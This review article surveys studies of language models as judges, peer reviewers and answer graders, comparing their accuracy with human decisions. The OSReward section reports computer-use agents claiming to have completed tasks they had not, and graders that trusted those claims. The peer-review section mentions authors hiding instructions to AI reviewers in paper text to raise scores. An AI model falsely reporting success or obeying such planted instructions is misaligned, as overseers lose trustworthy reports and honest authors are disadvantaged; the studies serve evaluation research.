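The precedent in the war-crimes appeal was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges, using a legal question with a more definite answer. In the case, a woman is badly hurt in a car driven by a friend, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

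In some versions the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, and in others the states were reversed. The researchers told some judges that they sat in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. They told the rest that they sat in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends lived at the time, because two South Dakota cases in the file had reached that result. A ruling is "legally correct" if it follows whichever test applies. The researchers also varied which friend was more sympathetic, but this had no clear effect on the judges or GPT-5.

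GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions. The judges reached it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%.

Scoring GPT-5 on agreement with the judges would have made it look useless, because it would have matched them only in the 52% of cases they got right. A program that always answered "Nebraska" would have agreed with 69% of the judges, although Nebraska was the correct answer in only 54% of their cases.

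A model can be about as accurate as judges but decide cases very differently. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 50% of the time, about as often as the judges. It applied the law of the friends' home state in every case, including the Wyoming cases, where that was the wrong test.

### Did the judges make mistakes?

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge, partly because they doubt the answer key. In the Wyoming versions, 10 of 13 judges matched it, but in the South Dakota versions only 22 of 48 did. Under the South Dakota test, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment says only that a shared home state is "likely" to prevail. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the hospital treatment were all in Kansas, and Posner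 and Saran are not sure this was wrong. It may be a case like Hart's toy car in the park, where two careful officials can reach different answers.

They also suspect that some judges thought the cap unjust. In the South Dakota versions, 17 of 23 judges departed from the expected answer when it would have imposed the cap, compared with 9 of 25 when it would have avoided it. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, including Kansas's in 2019, soon after the judges took part. The numbers are too small to establish that the cap was the reason.

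In 14 of the 26 South Dakota departures, the judge wrote that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved to another state after the accident, but the test depends on where they lived when it happened. This mistake appeared in 5 of the 9 opinions that departed in favour of the cap and 9 of the 17 that avoided it, so most of these judges had probably misread the test rather than used the move as an excuse to avoid a cap they disliked. GPT-4o, which was right in 90% of its runs, made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings, while GPT-5 never made it.

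The judges had less than an hour and no clerks, so they would probably make fewer mistakes like this in a real case. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often judges follow the law in court, but misreading the law under these conditions still isn't good judgment.

GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as the law students did, and the students followed the precedent more closely than the judges. Posner and Saran also argue that if following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better judge, students would be better judges than professionals, which they find hard to believe. Posner asked a lecture audience in April 2026 whether they would want law students to be judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

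This argument proves less than it seems to. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial, weighing testimony or writing an opinion that guides later courts, but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. In both experiments the researchers supplied settled facts, so nobody had to decide which witness to believe. Paar (2026) argues that AI systems lack the social skills that fact-finding requires, and neither experiment tested this claim.

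The more general case for the judges is that rules can't anticipate everything, and a judge who sees that a rule would produce an injustice may know something that the people who wrote it didn't. On this view, which lawyers call legal realism, departing from the rule in such cases keeps the law tolerable and helps it to develop. Some judges have also defended a role for emotion. The US Supreme Court justice William Brennan, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called a judge's passionate responses "not only an inevitable but a desirable part of the judicial process". But Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) point out in *Heart Versus Head* that judicial oaths require judges to put their feelings towards litigants aside.

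The two experiments give the realist view uneven support. Both judges who refused to apply the cap in Wyoming said openly that a public-policy exception allowed them to refuse. An appeal court could accept or reject that reason. In the war-crimes appeal, nobody could review the influence of the defendant's character, because no judge admitted to it.

The pattern of those rulings doesn't look much like mercy either. When the precedent supported reversal, which is when mercy would have been easiest to grant, the judges still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction 83% of the time, almost as often as the unsympathetic defendant's. Nearly all of the difference in how they ruled on the two men came from the version in which the precedent was against the defendant. It is hard to see what principle would produce this pattern, though with so few judges it may be chance.

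So of the judges' departures from the formal rule, those involving the cap are the most likely to be justified, and the misread addresses are the clearest errors. An AI system trained on the judges' rulings would learn from both with no indication of which was which. A system that always follows the formal rule avoids those errors, but it also applies the cap where a good judge might find a lawful reason not to.

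Some objections to AI judges don't depend on accuracy. In the same lecture, Posner said that in a very close case he would want a person "to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Sentencing without an answer key

Judges usually choose a sentence from a range, so researchers can't look up the correct one. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. It used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and every model was closer to the average than the judges were. The study acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown, but argues that a model that beats the judges on this benchmark is closer to "any plausible ground truth".

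A model that comes closer than individual judges to the judges' average sentence isn't necessarily more accurate, because it also matches any leniency or harshness the judges share. Suppose a third of judges give four years, a third give six and a third give eight. A model that always gives six years matches the average, while the judges miss it by 1.3 years on average. If the right sentence is six years, the model is more accurate than the judges. If the right sentence is eight years, the model is always wrong by two years, and the judges are wrong by four, two and zero years, which also averages two.

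The lower variation may still be worth having. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances shouldn't get different sentences because different judges heard their cases, even if nobody knows what the ideal sentence is.

### Judges with a language model to help them

Courts can also give judges a language model but leave the decision to the judges. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested this in Pakistan with JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on the country's statutes and court rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts into three groups. One group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Training judges to use JudgeGPT raised their use of it about fourfold compared with the general course.

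The court records count resolved cases by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more and fewer judges in the first group. A district with the median share of these judges resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase equal to 6.3% of the average district's total. The judges didn't report working longer hours. Appeal rates fell slightly, and a language model graded the written judgments slightly higher.

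The judges mostly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and to help with drafting. The training steered them towards tasks such as summarising and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to check. The trial is therefore good evidence that a language model can speed up the work around a decision, but it provides much less evidence about whether the decisions were right. Mehmood and colleagues use appeals as a rough measure of quality, but a litigant may accept a wrong ruling because an appeal costs too much or because a well-written judgment makes the ruling look sound.

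## Can an automated reviewer tell a good paper from an accepted one?

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees independently review the same papers, and the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Developers of automated reviewers try to match decisions like these, so the NeurIPS results help us judge how much it means for a reviewer to score well against human decisions.

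### Sending a paper to two committees

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two groups. Each group reviewed every chosen paper and decided whether to accept it. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe repeating the experiment in 2021 with more papers, without telling the committees.

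| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with other reviewers. Many of the disputed papers were near the acceptance threshold. In 2021, committees could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if those marks count as partial agreement, disagreement falls to 16.0%. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

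To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the opinion shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the remainder, which was the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, shared and individual opinion each accounted for about half of the variation in scores. In their simulation of a conference with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. The real figure was about 50%, which is within the margin of error for so few papers.

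Averaging more reviewers would reduce this noise, but Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They add that if committees make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because a kind of paper that one committee unfairly dislikes then has a chance with the next one.

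### Did higher scores go to better papers?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, most of which had appeared elsewhere, the correlation was weak (0.22). One of these rejected papers has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

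This is an imperfect test of the reviewers. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and a sound paper on an unfashionable subject may get little. The accepted papers also had fairly good scores across the board, which makes a correlation among them harder to find. But the reviewers had separately rated each paper's likely impact, and even that rating had a correlation of only 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract readers.

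A system that learned to predict acceptance decisions perfectly would be copying choices that depended partly on luck. Among the papers it accepted, its scores would probably be of very little help in predicting which ones other researchers would use.

### The Automated Reviewer

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present The AI Scientist, a system that thinks up machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. They also built the Automated Reviewer because they needed to grade many of these papers. OpenAI's language model o4-mini writes five separate reviews of a paper following NeurIPS's guidelines, then acts as a senior reviewer and combines them into one decision to accept or reject.

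Lu and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the share of accepted papers that the system accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A system that rejects everything gets 0% on one and 100% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however many papers the conference rejected. (Since the conference's decision counts as the right answer, this is a measure of agreement.)

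For a human comparison, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and treated one committee's decisions as the right answers for the other.

| | Accepted papers it accepts | Rejected papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy | All decisions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% | 73% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% | 65% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% | 63% |
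| Always "reject", ICLR 2017–2024 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| Always "reject", ICLR 2025 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 56% |

The 2025 figures are more trustworthy because o4-mini's training data may have included decisions from earlier years. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance" and scores new AI papers as reliably as human reviewers do.

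The Automated Reviewer and the human committee have matching balanced accuracy, but they make very different mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted. The Automated Reviewer rejected few of the papers that ICLR accepted, but it accepted about half of those that ICLR rejected. At these rates, it would have accepted about 66% of the 2025 papers in the test, whereas the conference accepted 44% of them. A conference with limited space would need a stricter threshold to use its decisions.

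The comparison also uses different papers from different conferences, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, but decisions at the two conferences may be about equally noisy. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR's reviews from 2017 to 2025. Its simulated pairs of committees for 2021 disagree about as often as the real pairs at NeurIPS did.

### How high would a perfect reviewer score?

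Suppose that 25 of every 100 papers deserve acceptance, and that each of two committees accepts 17 of these and 8 of the others. If the committees make their mistakes independently, each will accept about half of the papers the other accepts, as the NeurIPS committees did, and one committee's balanced accuracy against the other's decisions will be about 66%.

A reviewer who knew which 25 papers deserved acceptance would accept 17 of the 25 papers the committee accepted (68%) and reject 67 of the 75 it rejected (89%). Her balanced accuracy against the committee's decisions would be about 79%, and the missing 21 points would all be due to the committee's mistakes.

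In this example, a committee that judges 84 of 100 papers correctly scores 66%. A system that judges merit less well than the committee could also score 66% if it shared more of the committee's prejudices. The Automated Reviewer's result therefore shows that it predicts ICLR's decisions much better than chance, but not whether it judges papers as well as a committee does.

Combining five reviews doesn't settle this either, because a misjudgment that the model makes every time will appear in all five.

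Lu and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to compare AI-written papers, and found that newer language models produced papers with higher scores. They had checked its decisions only on papers that people submitted to ICLR, and AI-written papers may have different faults. For a more independent test, they sent three of the AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' permission. One scored well enough to be accepted, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

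### Predicting scores as well as decisions

Other systems give papers a numerical score, so an editor can choose the threshold. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested one of these systems on 300 ICLR submissions, with preregistered hypotheses. A randomly chosen accepted paper scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time. The conference rejected an unusually large share of the lowest-scoring fifth, which included none of the conference's top-rated papers. The same language model, given only a paragraph of instructions, did almost as well as the full system, though its scores varied more from run to run.

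These scores might therefore help an editor find weak papers, which the human reviewers of 2014 were also better at than finding strong ones. But the test still treats the conference's decisions as correct. It would be more informative to compare the scores with what happened to the papers afterwards, as Cortes and Lawrence did with human scores. That is hard to do fairly, because a model trained after the papers came out may have learned which ones became famous.

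Individual reviewers' scores are harder to predict. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 papers submitted for a 2025 conference on language technology. Two human reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.31. The correlation between scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and human scores was 0.28 with the best of five sets of instructions and averaged 0.18 across all five. These two figures overstate the model's agreement with reviewers, because they compare its score with whichever human score was closest. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 with its best instructions missed the average human score by 0.71 points, while always guessing 2.5 would have missed by 0.64.

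This may be partly because one person's score is a noisier target than a decision based on several reviews. A model that sorts accepted from rejected papers well isn't necessarily good at matching a person's scores.

### What participants thought at AAAI-26

A reviewer can also be useful by pointing out faults, whatever decision it would make. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the literature. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. This cost less than a dollar per paper. The organisers clearly labelled the AI reviews, used them alongside human reviews and allowed no scores or recommendations in them.

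A voluntary survey of authors, reviewers and senior committee members received 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Of the respondents who rated AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. On average, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine questions. The largest gap was in identifying technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. Respondents also thought that AI reviews contained more technical errors than human ones and put too much emphasis on minor issues.

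These answers come from people who chose to respond, and they may have liked or disliked the AI reviews more strongly than everyone else. Some of the average gap could also reflect who answered which questionnaire. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they preferred AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. Authors may also rate a review more favorably when it can't recommend rejecting their paper.

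The people making the decisions were more reserved. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

### Planting errors in published papers

How much people like a review is a poor guide to whether its criticisms are true, so Biswas and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They made 783 altered copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference by having a language model plant one error in each copy. Each error affected the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance, so the test is called SPECS. A separate call to the language model then checked whether each review had identified the planted error. Two people checked 40 of these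 judgments, and both agreed with 39.

The AAAI-26 system found 64% of the planted errors, compared with 43% when the same test used a single instruction to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness, such as mistakes in equations or proofs (76%), and of evaluation, such as a missing comparison (75%). It found only 45% of the errors related to significance. Survey respondents similarly complained that AI reviews were weak at judging how new or important a paper was.

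Some of the planted errors were minor. Two people independently inspected a sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were faults a reviewer should report and nine were not. They disagreed about the other four. A good reviewer might ignore some of the errors that the test counts as missed, so the true detection rate for serious faults could be higher than 64%. It could also be lower, if the system was better at finding minor errors than serious ones.

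SPECS doesn't measure false alarms either. A reviewer who complained about everything would find most of the planted errors but would be no help in deciding which papers were sound. And since no humans reviewed the altered papers, the test can't confirm the impression reported in the survey that AI reviews were better than human ones at finding technical errors.

### Scientists check the criticisms one by one

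Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same versions that the human reviewers had read, and had access to supplementary files and any code. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews of papers in their own fields.

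They decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated how much it mattered, and if it mattered at all, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|
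| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human reviewers, and the other two models roughly matched them.

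The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. This limit may have helped the models, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. The table gives the share of criticisms that were good, and a reviewer limited to five will probably leave out the weakest. The human reviewers' share might also have been higher if they had submitted only their five best points.

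The scientists' ratings are also judgments. When two scientists rated the same 908 criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%. The models' advantage over the best human reviewers depends on the significance ratings, which are the least reliable, though noise alone shouldn't favour either side.

This is the best evidence here that AI reviewers can find real faults. It doesn't test whether they can sort good papers from bad, because the journals had published all 82.

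### Why more AI reviewers add less

The human reviews contained no match for 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and scientists judged 82% of those new points correct. An AI reviewer can therefore add something to a human panel. Replacing the panel would lose a lot, because three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and found that two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The models came from three companies, so using models from several companies doesn't produce the variety of a human panel.

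The scientists' comments describe mistakes that kept recurring in the AI reviews. The most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist assessing the review replied that the research centre CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. The facts in the criticism were right, but the demand was out of place. (A field's customs can be bad ones, so an outsider who ignores them won't always be wrong.)

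Other mistakes were easier to confirm. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper contained an equation for that correction. Kim and colleagues blame the difficulty of keeping track of long papers with many supplementary files.

The AI reviewers also did work that people tend to skip. GPT-5.2 read one paper's code and found that the paper didn't make clear which version of a central calculation the researchers had run. The scientist was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

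### Generous marks and missing complaints

A reviewer can find faults and still give a paper too high a mark. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models review 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Most models gave higher marks than the human reviewers had, especially to weak papers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B marked the NeurIPS papers an average of 2.4 points too high on a ten-point scale. But GPT-5.4 was about half a point stricter than the human reviewers on the ICLR papers.

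This is compatible with Georgantas's finding that low scores identify weak papers. A model that gives weak papers a 6 and strong papers a 7 ranks them correctly, even if human reviewers gave the weak ones a 3. An editor could adjust the threshold, but an author who reads only her own review would get the wrong impression of her paper's quality.

Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, asked six OpenAI models to decide on 137 manuscripts. People had accepted about 67% of them. Some of the models accepted more than 98%, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about as many as people had. All six still did extremely poorly on accuracy, by which Verma and Landrum mean agreement with the human outcomes. Matching the overall acceptance rate is easier than matching the individual decisions. A program that accepted 67% of the manuscripts at random would match only about 56% of the human decisions.

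The models' criticisms also differ from people's. In Li and colleagues' study, nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than people did, with a gap of 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4. Several criticised reproducibility more, as GPT-5.2 did with the physics paper. A language model may have less trouble with a badly organised paper than a tired person does, and so be less likely to mention the poor organisation. If so, it will miss a fault that matters to human readers and that Cortes and Lawrence suspect is related to a paper's later influence.

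Li and colleagues also found that authors can raise the marks many models give by hiding instructions to the reviewer in a paper's text.

### Do famous institutions get better marks?

Human reviewers tend to favour papers from well-known institutions when they can see where the authors work, and a model trained on human writing might have learned to do the same. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues tested five openly available models on 200 papers about organ transplants. Each model read three versions of every paper, one with no affiliation, one with a prestigious affiliation and one with a less prestigious affiliation, and guessed which quarter of the journal rankings the paper had come from.

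The affiliation made no statistically significant difference for any model. Two models came close to significance, but their results did not fit a preference for prestige. Qwen 2.5, for instance, put slightly more papers in the bottom quarter when they had the prestigious affiliation.

The result is encouraging but weak, because the models were bad at the task. The best one chose the right quarter 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the models put most papers in the middle two quarters regardless of content. A model that barely responds to differences between papers may not respond to the authors' employer either, but a more discerning model might. The answer key is also doubtful. Shen and colleagues cite medical research that puts the correlation between an article's quality and its journal's impact at only about 0.4, so a model that recognised an excellent paper in a minor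 journal would be marked wrong.

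## Do language models that grade answers measure correctness?

Besides having language models review papers, developers have them grade other models' answers, and use the grades to rank those models or train them further. Many of the questions have a known solution, so researchers can check how often a grader is right as well as how often it agrees with people.

### Ways to use a grader

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three ways to grade answers with a language model. In pairwise comparison, the model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the model scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, the model also gets a reference solution to compare with the answer. Many developers now write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and ask the model for a verdict on each one.

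Comparing every pair of models soon takes a lot of computation, because ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes graders.

A language model can grade answers much more accurately when it has a reference solution. When GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions, twice each, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. It did so in six trials when it reasoned step by step first, and in three when it had a reference solution. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem when asked separately, but misjudged other models' answers to it.

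A rubric splits one verdict into several smaller ones, but someone still has to decide how much each criterion matters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and detail. When two graders picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality (excluding two graders that depended heavily on the order of the answers). For example, 19 graders split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

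Much of the disagreement was therefore about priorities, where neither grader had to be wrong. But graders who picked different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate, and when two graders disagree about facts, usually one of them has made a mistake.

### From matching people to being right

Zheng and colleagues justified using language models as graders by GPT-4's agreement with people, which suited their aim of replacing human preferences. Researchers still choose graders by their agreement with people for tasks that depend less on taste. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, uses Gemini 3 Pro as its grader because that model's scores correlated best with those of three legal experts.

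Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) object in *JudgeBench* that crowdworkers in a hurry can't reliably check a difficult proof or computer program, and may pick whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. They argue that a grader comparing two answers should first consider whether each follows the instructions, then whether each is correct, and consider style only if both pass.

To test graders on correctness, Tan and colleagues collected hard questions with known answers from exams, logic puzzles, and maths and coding contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both answers, a grader could learn little from their style. Each grader saw all 350 pairs in both orders and got no credit if its choice changed with the order.

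GPT-4o picked the right answer in 56.6% of pairs, while a grader that guessed but stuck to its guess would get 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, reached 80.9%. The test was especially hard for GPT-4o because it used questions that model struggled with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the same pairs, but only 44.8% on a second set made from its own answers.

Newer models do much better. Cao and colleagues tested graders on a quarter of JudgeBench's pairs, and two openly available models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.6-27B, scored 93.5% and 90.9%. The same two models matched people's votes only about 64% of the time on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. A developer who looked only at agreement with those votes could not tell how well these models recognise a correct answer.

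Cao and colleagues also tried replacing each grader's overall verdict with a weighted sum of its judgments on the 87 qualities. This resembles Goldberg's formulas for psychologists, except that they fitted the weights to the verdicts in each dataset instead of to the grader's own verdicts. For Kimi-K3, the weighted sum raised agreement with the human votes on Zheng and colleagues' questions from 72.8% to 81.2%, but lowered the JudgeBench score from 93.5% to 80.5%. A sum of general qualities seems to capture much of what people like while losing some of the grader's ability to spot a wrong answer. (With 87 weights and only a few hundred JudgeBench pairs to fit them to, overfitting may explain part of the loss.)

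Tan and colleagues also asked some of the graders to solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because guessing is right half the time on pairs and much less often on the questions. Still, models that solved more questions were generally better at judging the answers. Judging was easier than solving in maths for all four models that took both tests, but harder in coding. A grader without a reference solution is therefore likely to be least reliable on questions it couldn't answer itself.

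### Order, length and family resemblance

Early graders often changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped. When Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and the first version of Claude did so 24% of the time. To account for this, they asked once in each order and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

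The style of answers now biases graders more than their order does. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five graders and measured a bias of at most 0.04 from answer order, compared with 0.10 to 0.76 from answer style. Three of the graders favored longer answers, Claude favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no length bias.

Correcting for length helps only if length is unrelated to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested the correction on a set of machine-written summaries in which people had rated the longer ones higher. The correction made the grader worse at finding the summaries that people rated best.

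A grader may also favour its own answers. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's answers won 10% more often when GPT-4 graded them than when people did, and the first Claude's won 25% more often when that model graded them. But the data was too limited to establish that this was self-preference.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People compared the answers in each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In nine of 12 combinations of a grader and a model from its own family, the grader picked that model's answers more often than people and unrelated graders did, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points.

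The largest of these gaps was GPT-5's preference for answers by GPT-4. Having the same developer doesn't fully explain the effect, since GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but was biased against GPT-4's by 7.0. The effect was larger for overall quality and naturalness than for safety. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so a company that ranks models with its own grader could put the wrong one first.

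### Accepting unfinished work

Developers also use these graders on computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. The grader gets a record of screenshots and the agent's actions and written reasoning, and decides whether the agent completed the task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 graders on 1,019 of these records. Three people had judged each record independently, and two senior reviewers had settled any disagreements.

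The best grader, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Overall, graders accepted failed attempts three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Among the strongest graders, the ratio was about two to one. Failures made up 57% of the records, so graders had somewhat more chances to accept a failure than to reject a success, but not nearly enough to explain the three-to-one ratio.

Sun and colleagues also put together 284 hard cases, including many in which the agent claimed to have finished but hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8 graded 69.7% of these correctly. About 70% of the attempts had failed, so a program that rejected everything would have done about as well. Another grader, Qwen3-VL-30B, caught only 1.5% of the failures.

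Sun and colleagues altered the records to find out what the graders relied on. Changing which screenshots the graders saw changed their accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. The graders relied mainly on the agent's own account, so a false report of success could mislead them.

Hiding the agent's reasoning isn't a good remedy, though. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept the actions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so the reasoning helped more often than it misled. They suggest explicitly telling graders to check that the task is complete, but haven't tested this.

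### Essays and exams

Programs marked essays decades before language models existed. In the 1960s Ellis Page, an American education researcher, built one that used features a computer could count, such as length and punctuation. Its scores matched human markers' scores about as well as the markers' scores matched each other. The program had no information about what the essays meant, but good essays also tend to be longer and use a wider vocabulary.

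In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a generator that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. The programs could make this mistake and still have a good record of agreement with human graders, because hardly any of the essays behind that record were long, fluent and meaningless.

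Language models respond to much more of an essay's content, but they can still mark very differently from people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language models and two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give no explanation. One test used essays by learners of English, which human raters had scored on several criteria. The human raters put 36.3% of scores at the top two levels, while Jev and the language models put at most 4.2% there. Jev and the language models matched the human score exactly in 13% to 30% of cases, while one human rater matched the others in 51%.

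Part of the gap comes from rounding. Nearly half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels, and the study rounded them up. But Decider matched 47% to 51% of the same rounded scores, so rounding can't be the main reason the others matched so few.

Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric text that the graders received. If so, the graders may have applied the rubric text correctly and still not matched the raters' standard. A developer who knows that a grader is a level too strict can add a level to every score, but needs some human scores to find that out.

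Law exams are harder to judge because there may be no single correct grade. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a study in which Eric Posner and other professors had a language model regrade final exams in four core subjects. The model's grades correlated highly with the professors' grades, especially when the model had a detailed rubric. In some cases, the match was nearly as close as when a professor grades the same exams twice.

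Posner says of these exams that "there isn't an objective grade," only a range of reasonable ones. He expects a language model to be fairer than a professor because it doesn't get tired halfway through the pile. Greater consistency would be a benefit, as it would in sentencing. But a high correlation doesn't show that the model's grades fall within the reasonable range. A model could have the same correlation if it marked every exam too harshly, or if it graded ordinary answers well and original ones badly.

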